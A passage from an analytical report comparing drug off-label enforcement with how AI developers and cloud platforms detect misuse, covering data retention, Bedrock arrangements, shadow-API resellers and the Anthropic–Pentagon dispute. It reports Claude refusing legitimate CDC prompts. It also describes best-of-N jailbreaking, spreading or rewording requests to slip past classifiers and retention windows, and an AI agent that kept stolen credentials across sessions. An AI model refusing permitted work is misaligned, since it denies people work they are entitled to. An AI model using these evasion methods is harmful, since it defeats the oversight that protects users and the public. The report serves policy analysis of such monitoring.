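Prescription data is also weak evidence of off-label promotion, because doctors often prescribe off-label without any encouragement from a company. Drug companies can buy records of what individual doctors prescribe, and they use them to choose whom to visit and to calculate bonuses. But GAO cites a study of 160 drugs in which more than a fifth of prescriptions were off-label, and *Informational Shocks, Off-Label Prescribing, and the Effects of Physician Detailing*, which linked sales visits to medical charts, found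 that visits had only a small effect on off-label prescriptions of the antipsychotic Seroquel. The rate of off-label prescribing, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether a partner followed the rules.

Forms filled in by doctors would be the best of these checks, because they record what the representative said. There is no well-known case of an originator using them to police a promotion partner.

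### Who might report misuse of an AI model?

In both studies, most cases came from people with inside knowledge or a motive to complain. For an AI model, the equivalents are the staff of the distribution partner and its customers, and rival suppliers that lose business to a company willing to ignore the rules. For a private system, the most likely source is an employee of the integrator that built it.

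That employee may have no legal right to a reward, because breaking a usage policy doesn't necessarily involve fraud or public money. But a developer could offer its own reward, and its contracts could require partners to tell their staff how to contact the developer and not to retaliate against anyone who does.

A developer may also have a source of evidence that drug originators lacked. Every prompt passes through a computer that someone controls, whereas a conversation in a doctor's office usually leaves no transcript.

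## What can an AI developer see when its model runs on a partner's platform?

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS handles the prompts that customers send to Claude, and Anthropic doesn't see them. Detecting misuse there depends on how long AWS stores the prompts, who may read them and who receives the warning when something looks wrong. Anthropic and AWS changed these arrangements several times between June and December 2026.

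### How a platform detects misuse

A classifier scores each request as it arrives, so it can act immediately. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model for general use, in June 2026. According to AWS's launch announcement, when a prompt looked harmful in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

A single request often reveals too little to identify misuse. An OpenAI executive gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from the company's own security staff. To connect the two, the platform has to store traffic and search it for patterns across conversations and accounts.

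Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another pattern, "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each version had a hypothetical 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A classifier scores each request separately, but a search of stored traffic would show that one attacker sent all 300.

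Stored traffic also helps a developer detect the use of stolen login details, because a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on an attack against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

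People then review the flagged cases, because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a platform handles a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. About 8% of the flags would be correct, so a platform that suspended every flagged customer would mostly punish innocent ones.

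Even a reviewer who reads the prompts may not learn what the customer does with the answers.

### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the platform deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. The classifier still works because it scores each request during processing. But the platform can't search past traffic for patterns, and reviewers can't read the deleted prompts and answers.

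By default, OpenAI keeps logs of customers' model use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It lets approved customers keep their prompts and answers out of these logs, but makes those customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. OpenAI therefore has less evidence of its own about these customers than about others, and relies more on them to police themselves.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them. It can also withdraw zero retention for a specific customer and model to investigate severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content, but OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. A customer that receives this notice can change its behaviour, just as a sales representative can when they know that Janssen's staff will be joining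 a visit.

### Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic designated Fable 5 and a more restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, as its first Covered Models, meaning models whose capabilities make them subject to extra retention, review and access rules on every platform. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all prompts and answers, even for business customers who previously had zero retention.

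On Bedrock, customers had to choose a setting that let AWS send their Fable 5 traffic to Anthropic, which also required human review. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". But if a classifier blocked a request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, AWS did not share that answer with Anthropic.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in limited circumstances, such as when automated systems had flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

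Some customers objected anyway, because keeping prompts inside AWS had been one of Bedrock's main attractions. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a German user who called the change a deal breaker. Another user handled health data. US law requires a privacy contract for that, and the user had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, a security researcher complained that AWS had given no warning. One command could start the sharing for a whole account before the customer's security team had heard of the feature. These were individual complaints, but Anthropic later said many of the businesses it consulted had similar difficulties.

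The original arrangement was interrupted after three days, on 12 June, when Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 is now generally available again, but on different terms. Anthropic designated its successor, Fable 5.1, a Covered Model on 31 August. When AWS introduced Fable 5.1, customers no longer had to share their data with Anthropic.

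Under the current rules, AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and searches it with automated classifiers. AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag, according to AWS's page on abuse detection. Bedrock blocks requests from customers who haven't agreed to this review. The old data-sharing setting remains, but AWS now calls it "legacy" and sends nothing to Anthropic under it. AWS stores nothing for Opus 4.8, which isn't a Covered Model.

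AWS therefore monitors Fable more closely than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic can no longer see usage directly, as it briefly could. AWS carries out the human review that Anthropic requires as a condition of access, and it earns money from the customers it reviews. Its public documentation doesn't commit it to telling Anthropic how many cases its staff examined or what they decided, although the companies' private contract may. Without that information, Anthropic can't tell whether few reported violations in a month means that customers followed the rules or that AWS's reviewers missed violations.

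### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a further change in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

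Anthropic calls these warnings Safety Cases. They contain no prompts or answers, and customers can feed them into the software they already use for security alerts, according to Pogorelec. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the detection, so the traffic never reaches Anthropic.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that customers now have to find staff to handle the alerts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the rolling window. The length matters because an attacker could spread out requests so that too few fall within one window to form a pattern.

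The system reached its first customers in late November. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec described the system as a public beta, available to eligible organisations through Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come.

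Anthropic also made a temporary offer of zero data retention to customers waiting for the new system. Eligible businesses can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on these terms for their internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend the offer to their own business customers. AWS says zero retention for eligible Bedrock customers will last through 31 December 2026.

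Customers using the temporary offer are monitored less than they would be under either the June rules or the new safeguards. Classifiers still score each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer if it finds misuse, but nobody can search past traffic for an attack spread over several days. In August, Anthropic had called retention "essential" for detecting such attacks.

### Commercial pressure or privacy?

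Anthropic may have made these changes under pressure from customers it didn't want to lose. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that mandatory retention would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI announced on 19 August that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. Anthropic announced its new safeguards and the temporary offer 13 days later.

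The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic developed the safeguards with more than 100 customers, and Help Net Security reported that a group representing large banks had worked on them for months, so Anthropic must have started before OpenAI's announcement. But customers did put pressure on Anthropic, which relied heavily on sales through cloud platforms.

The other explanation is that the June rules made it hard for customers to meet their privacy duties. Many regulated businesses have strict rules about who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or confidential financial information, and Anthropic's staff, unlike their own, don't have permission to read it. Letting Anthropic store this data could also require them to notify every client and rewrite contracts. If these businesses had used a rival's model instead of Fable, Anthropic could not have monitored them at all.

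Whether the customer is a suitable reviewer depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief is using the customer's login details, or an AI agent is breaking into systems without permission, the customer is a victim and has good reason to act. A bank would probably also want to know if an employee was using Claude for fraud. But if the customer's managers approved the prohibited use, the warning goes to the people responsible, as if Janssen had asked Immunomedics to investigate its own sales visits without sharing the results.

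The automated search may not look for that kind of violation anyway. Anthropic's examples are about cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. They don't include political campaigning or surveillance, which are harder to recognise from prompts and which a customer is more likely to have approved.

Privacy is a good reason to keep prompts with the customer, but the developer could still receive warnings that contain no prompts. Anthropic's announcement describes warnings that go to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. A copy would help Anthropic notice a customer that received repeated warnings and did nothing.

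Commercial pressure better explains the temporary offer. Anthropic could have made customers wait for the new safeguards before using Fable without the June rules. Instead, it let eligible customers use the model without pattern searches for up to four months, though it limited the risk by choosing who was eligible.

### How OpenAI divides the evidence

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, sends the company a limited warning. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company learns the category and severity of a suspected violation but doesn't see the prompts. OpenAI can use the warning to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets a fuller alert and can investigate using its own records.

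The system began to reach customers on 22 September 2026, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. When a classifier flags an interaction, or random or other sampling selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage. The customer must keep the record for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is, but no copy of the record itself.

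OpenAI can't confirm a violation from only a category and a severity score, and most warnings could be false, as in the example of a million requests. But it can suspend a customer and invite an appeal. An innocent customer then has a good reason to share the relevant records, and a customer that refuses may lose access. OpenAI can therefore enforce its policy to some extent without reading everyone's prompts, if it is willing to risk suspending an innocent customer.

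In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He was speaking in August, before Anthropic announced new safeguards under which customers who adopt them hold both the case and the alert.

For OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. It doesn't share this traffic with OpenAI, and eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. Keeping only flagged traffic protects privacy better than keeping everything, but it means AWS can search for patterns only among the requests the classifier flagged. If each of an attacker's requests looks harmless by itself, AWS stores none of them and can't detect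 a pattern across them.

| Arrangement | Traffic stored for safety checks | Who holds it | Who may read flagged traffic | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, at launch in June 2026 | All, for 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and answers |
| Claude Fable models on Bedrock, current default | All, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS | No prompts or answers |
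| Claude Fable models, temporary zero retention | None | Nobody | Nobody | No stored traffic |
| Claude Fable models, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | A rolling window | Customer | Customer | No prompts or answers for staff to read |
| OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock, default | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS describes only automated analysis | No prompts or answers |
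| OpenAI directly, default | Abuse logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI | The logs |
| OpenAI directly, Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Flagged and sampled traffic, for 30 days | Customer | Customer | Category and severity of the alert |

The table leaves out images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law may require companies to keep and report.

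### Google's and Microsoft's platforms

For the Google-managed version of Claude, Google keeps the Covered Models' traffic in its own cloud, much as AWS does. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model itself. According to Anthropic, a Foundry customer with zero retention has to create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model, so that the customer can keep its other work under the old terms.

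Both cloud companies also monitor the use of other models. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on Azure described classifiers, a search for repeated abuse and review by Microsoft's own staff. Approved customers could turn off data storage and human review. According to Google's documentation, Google logged prompts for review when its classifiers detected suspicious activity. In both cases, the cloud company held the evidence rather than an outside developer.

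### How outsiders exposed a Microsoft customer

A cloud provider can also miss a serious violation by a customer it knows well. In August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

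Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it ordered another review, which found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

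Microsoft reached this conclusion by looking at its own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought. It didn't read the unit's stored data because, Smith said, its privacy commitments prevented that. He also said that the reporters had sources with information Microsoft couldn't access.

Microsoft already had those records before the Guardian's reporting, but didn't know what to look for. A cloud provider could compare high-risk customers' purchases with their stated purposes every year without opening their files. The case mainly concerned stored recordings rather than prompts to an AI model, but the same check could reveal a police force that buys far more AI processing than its stated purpose requires. This check would be much harder on classified networks, where a developer may be unable to see how customers use its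 model.

Microsoft's decision also shows that a cloud provider will sometimes act against an important customer. Microsoft acted after international press coverage had increased the damage to its reputation (*L* in the inequality). A private warning from a classifier would have put much less pressure on the company.

### Unauthorised resellers

Some users reach a model through resellers that the developer never approved. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models through the reseller's own accounts and don't disclose how they obtain it. Customers use them to avoid high prices, payment barriers or restrictions on their country. Approved cloud platforms such as Azure don't count.

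The researchers found these services by examining the published code behind academic papers. Among papers from two AI conferences, they identified 92 projects that used language models through an online service, 21 of which (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched more widely and found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

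A developer has little chance of enforcing its policy on users of these services. Their prompts arrive through the reseller's account, so activity by many unrelated people can look like one customer's. If the developer suspends the account, it cuts off all of them without learning who broke the rules. It then can't warn or sue the violators, and they can move to another reseller.

Customers may not even get the model they paid for. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers, using questions whose answers help to identify a model. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google but only about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' versions also behaved unpredictably on safety tests, and some scored nearly twice as high for harmful output as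 the official model.

The identification method is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results from three resellers don't describe the other 14. But if a reseller does substitute another model, the developer of the advertised model doesn't receive the user's prompts and may still be blamed for a harmful answer from the substitute.

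## What happened when Claude reached the US military through Palantir?

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026), they could use it for classified work through Amazon's top-secret cloud or Palantir's AI platform. A model like Claude usually makes up only 10% to 20% of a Palantir application, where it often makes the software easier to use or searches data.

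Anthropic's partners accepted its separate usage policy for this work, which was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

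At first, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) didn't treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### A question about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. It isn't clear what Claude did. Albergotti wrote that it appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but played no meaningful role in the capture.

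What Anthropic said to Palantir afterwards is disputed. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude. The official said the question implied disapproval, because the raid had involved gunfire. A senior defence official gave Albergotti a slightly different account, in which the subject came up at one of the companies' regular meetings. The Palantir executive was alarmed and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

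Anthropic called this account false and said it had not discussed the operation with any partner outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That statement is consistent with the Palantir executive having misread a technical conversation, and Anthropic later suggested in court that the episode was a misunderstanding. The California court found that the government's evidence did not show whether the question was about Claude's abilities, about ethics or about something else. Both sides agreed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he did not object to how it had used Claude.

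Even by the officials' account, Anthropic had not found a violation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company, wrote in a memo that Anthropic's terms "clearly permitted" the use it had questioned.

The episode suggests that just asking a partner about a sensitive customer can harm the company that asks. Palantir had little reason to share what it knew about the military's use of Claude. According to Albergotti, Palantir avoids, on principle, trying to control how the government uses its technology. It had more reason to warn its customer that a supplier might cause trouble.

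Janssen's contract with Immunomedics gave Janssen the right to audit records and join sales visits, so a request to do either didn't necessarily signal distrust. An AI developer could similarly arrange with an integrator to ask routine questions about each major client. A question after a controversial operation would then seem less like an accusation, though a military client might still refuse to let the integrator answer.

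### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

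The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Albergotti, who sympathized with this argument, compared Anthropic to a fighter jet manufacturer. The manufacturer may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force, but it doesn't ask the military to guarantee that no pilot will exceed that limit.

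The limits were also hard to define. The official who spoke to Axios said both had considerable grey areas. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons might or might not cover a system that shoots down incoming drones faster than a person could approve each shot. The official said it was unworkable to negotiate individual cases with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

Military planners also feared that they would come to rely on Palantir's software, then find out during an operation that Anthropic's terms didn't allow them to use it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who has to phone a supplier during a battle would reasonably see this process as a veto, even though exceptions are meant to make a policy more flexible.

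Albergotti cited the precedent of Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off his company's Starlink satellite internet during a Ukrainian military operation because he feared escalation. The comparison is weaker for Claude because Anthropic, as it later told the courts, could not switch off a model running on a classified network.

### Anthropic's case for two limits

Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit was mainly technical. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Like a drug label, the limit excludes a use for which the product has not been shown to be safe, and better evidence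 could justify lifting it.

The surveillance limit is based on a judgement about what the law should prohibit. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could automatically combine these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

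The Pentagon's argument about democratic authority is therefore stronger against the surveillance limit, where Anthropic wanted to prohibit something Congress had not. But a company can decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and the customer can buy elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

He also wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not hindered the military's use of Claude. That is weak evidence, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used it. The Pentagon's fear of a failure during a mission was also largely hypothetical. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to interfere with an operation.

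### What Anthropic can see on a classified network

Once Anthropic hands over a model to the Pentagon or a contractor such as Palantir, it has no further role in the Pentagon's systems. It cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic made the same point to an appeals court in Washington in April 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

The model doesn't change once it is running. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.

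The government version of Claude also has weaker safeguards than the commercial one. They score each prompt for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The California court therefore called the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". The only remaining limits on use are the customer's promise to follow the policy and the model's refusals.

Suppose an agency used a Palantir application to analyse location records it had bought on thousands of Americans. If it gave Claude a few records at a time, each request might look like an ordinary investigation, and Claude would probably answer. If Claude did recognise mass surveillance, it might refuse, but the agency could reword the request without Anthropic learning about either attempt. Only the government's side would see any pattern in the risk scores. The chance of detection, *p* in the inequality,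 would be close to zero unless an insider or a journalist exposed the programme.

Anthropic could not suspend the customer the way OpenAI suspended FoloToy. It could refuse to supply the next version, or train that version to refuse more requests, but neither would stop misuse of the version already in place.

Refusals are the only part of the policy that works without anyone monitoring use, but they are also the most likely to disrupt a mission. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, even though the agency's work was legitimate. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A version that refuses less is more dependable for the military, but it makes the policy depend more on the customer's promise.

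The war with Iran showed how little Anthropic could find out about the military's use of Claude. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed children at a school in Minab, Iran. Palantir's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision. Using Claude to help a human choose targets would not necessarily break the limit on autonomous weapons. Whether it did could depend on how carefully people checked the system's suggestions, which Anthropic could not observe.

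### The Pentagon's response

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

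On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

That last order threatened Anthropic's whole distribution network. *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) called it a potential death sentence for any company that relied on Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Taken literally, the order would have forced Amazon to choose between keeping its military contracts and selling Claude.

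Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that the law didn't give Hegseth this power. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the order. It also accepted that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

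The announcements immediately led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the FDA. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Developers had expected that insisting on a usage policy could lose them a customer, but this customer could also threaten a developer's sales to everyone else.

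### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's formal decision in March relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to go to a different court for each. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, compares the cases. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI disputes, summarised the second ruling in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

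| | California ruling | Washington ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Also "manipulating" a product so that it denies a function |
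| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Justified by the need to act quickly |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at openly insisting on a contract term. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier.

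Lin also concluded that the government's reasons kept changing. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

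The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition in the broader 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of an off switch didn't settle the matter either, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. The majority also worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

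The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ. The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' views of the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile. The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the contract term or his public criticism of it, because he made both in the same statement. Lin had good evidence that publicity mattered. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's comments in the press among the reasons its risk had increased, and Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" when he announced the designation. But Anthropic would probably have avoided the dispute if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The refusal seems to explain why the Pentagon wanted a new supplier, and the public criticism helps to explain why the Pentagon went much further than cancelling a contract.

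### What the Washington ruling means for usage policies

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law covered deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a security risk.

If she is right, the ruling penalises the developers with the strongest controls. The Pentagon has little reason to fear an interruption from a limit that is only written down, but it could call a limit trained into the model manipulation, even though training can actually prevent misuse. CCIA argued that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. Its members sell technology, so they have an interest in a narrower reading, but the majority's reasoning makes the concern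 plausible.

The ruling covers only what the Pentagon may exclude from its information systems and those of its contractors, and doesn't stop Anthropic from enforcing its policy against a commercial customer. Another limit is that the judges gave the Pentagon considerable deference because the case involved national security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company had received less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Five weeks later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because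 the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless a court intervenes, the Washington designation remains in force despite Anthropic's win in California.

### How Palantir and rival developers responded

Palantir kept the US military as a customer but changed its AI supplier. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that Palantir's products were integrated with Claude but would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg Law, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026). As of September, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

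In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has an interest in reassuring its clients. Still, the switch took less than a year, even though the official who spoke to Axios in February had conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other developers were "just behind" in specialised government work.

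As with FoloToy, a partner that can switch models has less to fear from losing access to one developer's models. Switching will become even easier as rival models improve and integrators design their software to work with several models.

Those rivals had already been more flexible than Anthropic. In February, the military was using models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI for unclassified work. All three companies had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, Axios reported. The official claimed that one of them had also agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, in both classified and unclassified work. By June, the Pentagon was testing all three companies' models as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

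OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. After a public backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon sought to amend the agreement and admitted it looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Chatham House. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information. His view warrants caution because he was criticising a competitor that had just taken his company's business.

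Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. If OpenAI accepted that language without exceptions, its usage policy could not prohibit anything the law allowed. Any further protection would have to come from the safety layer, and would depend on who operates the layer and who receives its warnings. If the layer worked like the monitoring in Anthropic's government models, OpenAI would not see the warnings.

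OpenAI could still try to negotiate stricter terms, but Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation as Anthropic.

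## Did penalties and restricted distribution stop off-label use?

American authorities can prosecute a company for promoting a drug off-label, recover the public money spent on it, supervise the company's marketing for years and, as a last resort, stop paying for its products. In 2012 Abbott faced the first three over the epilepsy drug Depakote, and the threat of the fourth.

### The legal tools

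A drug is legally misbranded if its maker promotes it for a use the FDA hasn't approved, according to the Justice Department's *Abbott Labs to Pay $1.5 Billion to Resolve Criminal & Civil Investigations*.

The FDA had approved Depakote to treat epileptic seizures and bipolar mania and to prevent migraines. Abbott admitted that from 1998 through 2006 it used a special sales force to promote the drug in nursing homes for controlling agitation and aggression in patients with dementia. In 1999 it had to stop a trial in such patients because of side effects such as drowsiness and dehydration. It also promoted Depakote for schizophrenia from 2001 through 2006. When a study failed to show that the drug helped, Abbott waited almost two years to tell its sales force.

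Abbott pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding. Misbranding is a felony when the company intends to defraud or mislead, as Purdue's affiliate admitted it did. Prosecutors can also charge executives who didn't know about a violation in their company, but they rarely do. *Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* (Almashat, Lang and colleagues, 2018) reports only one known case of a drug company executive going to jail on that basis. He served 15 days for failing to report oversized tablets.

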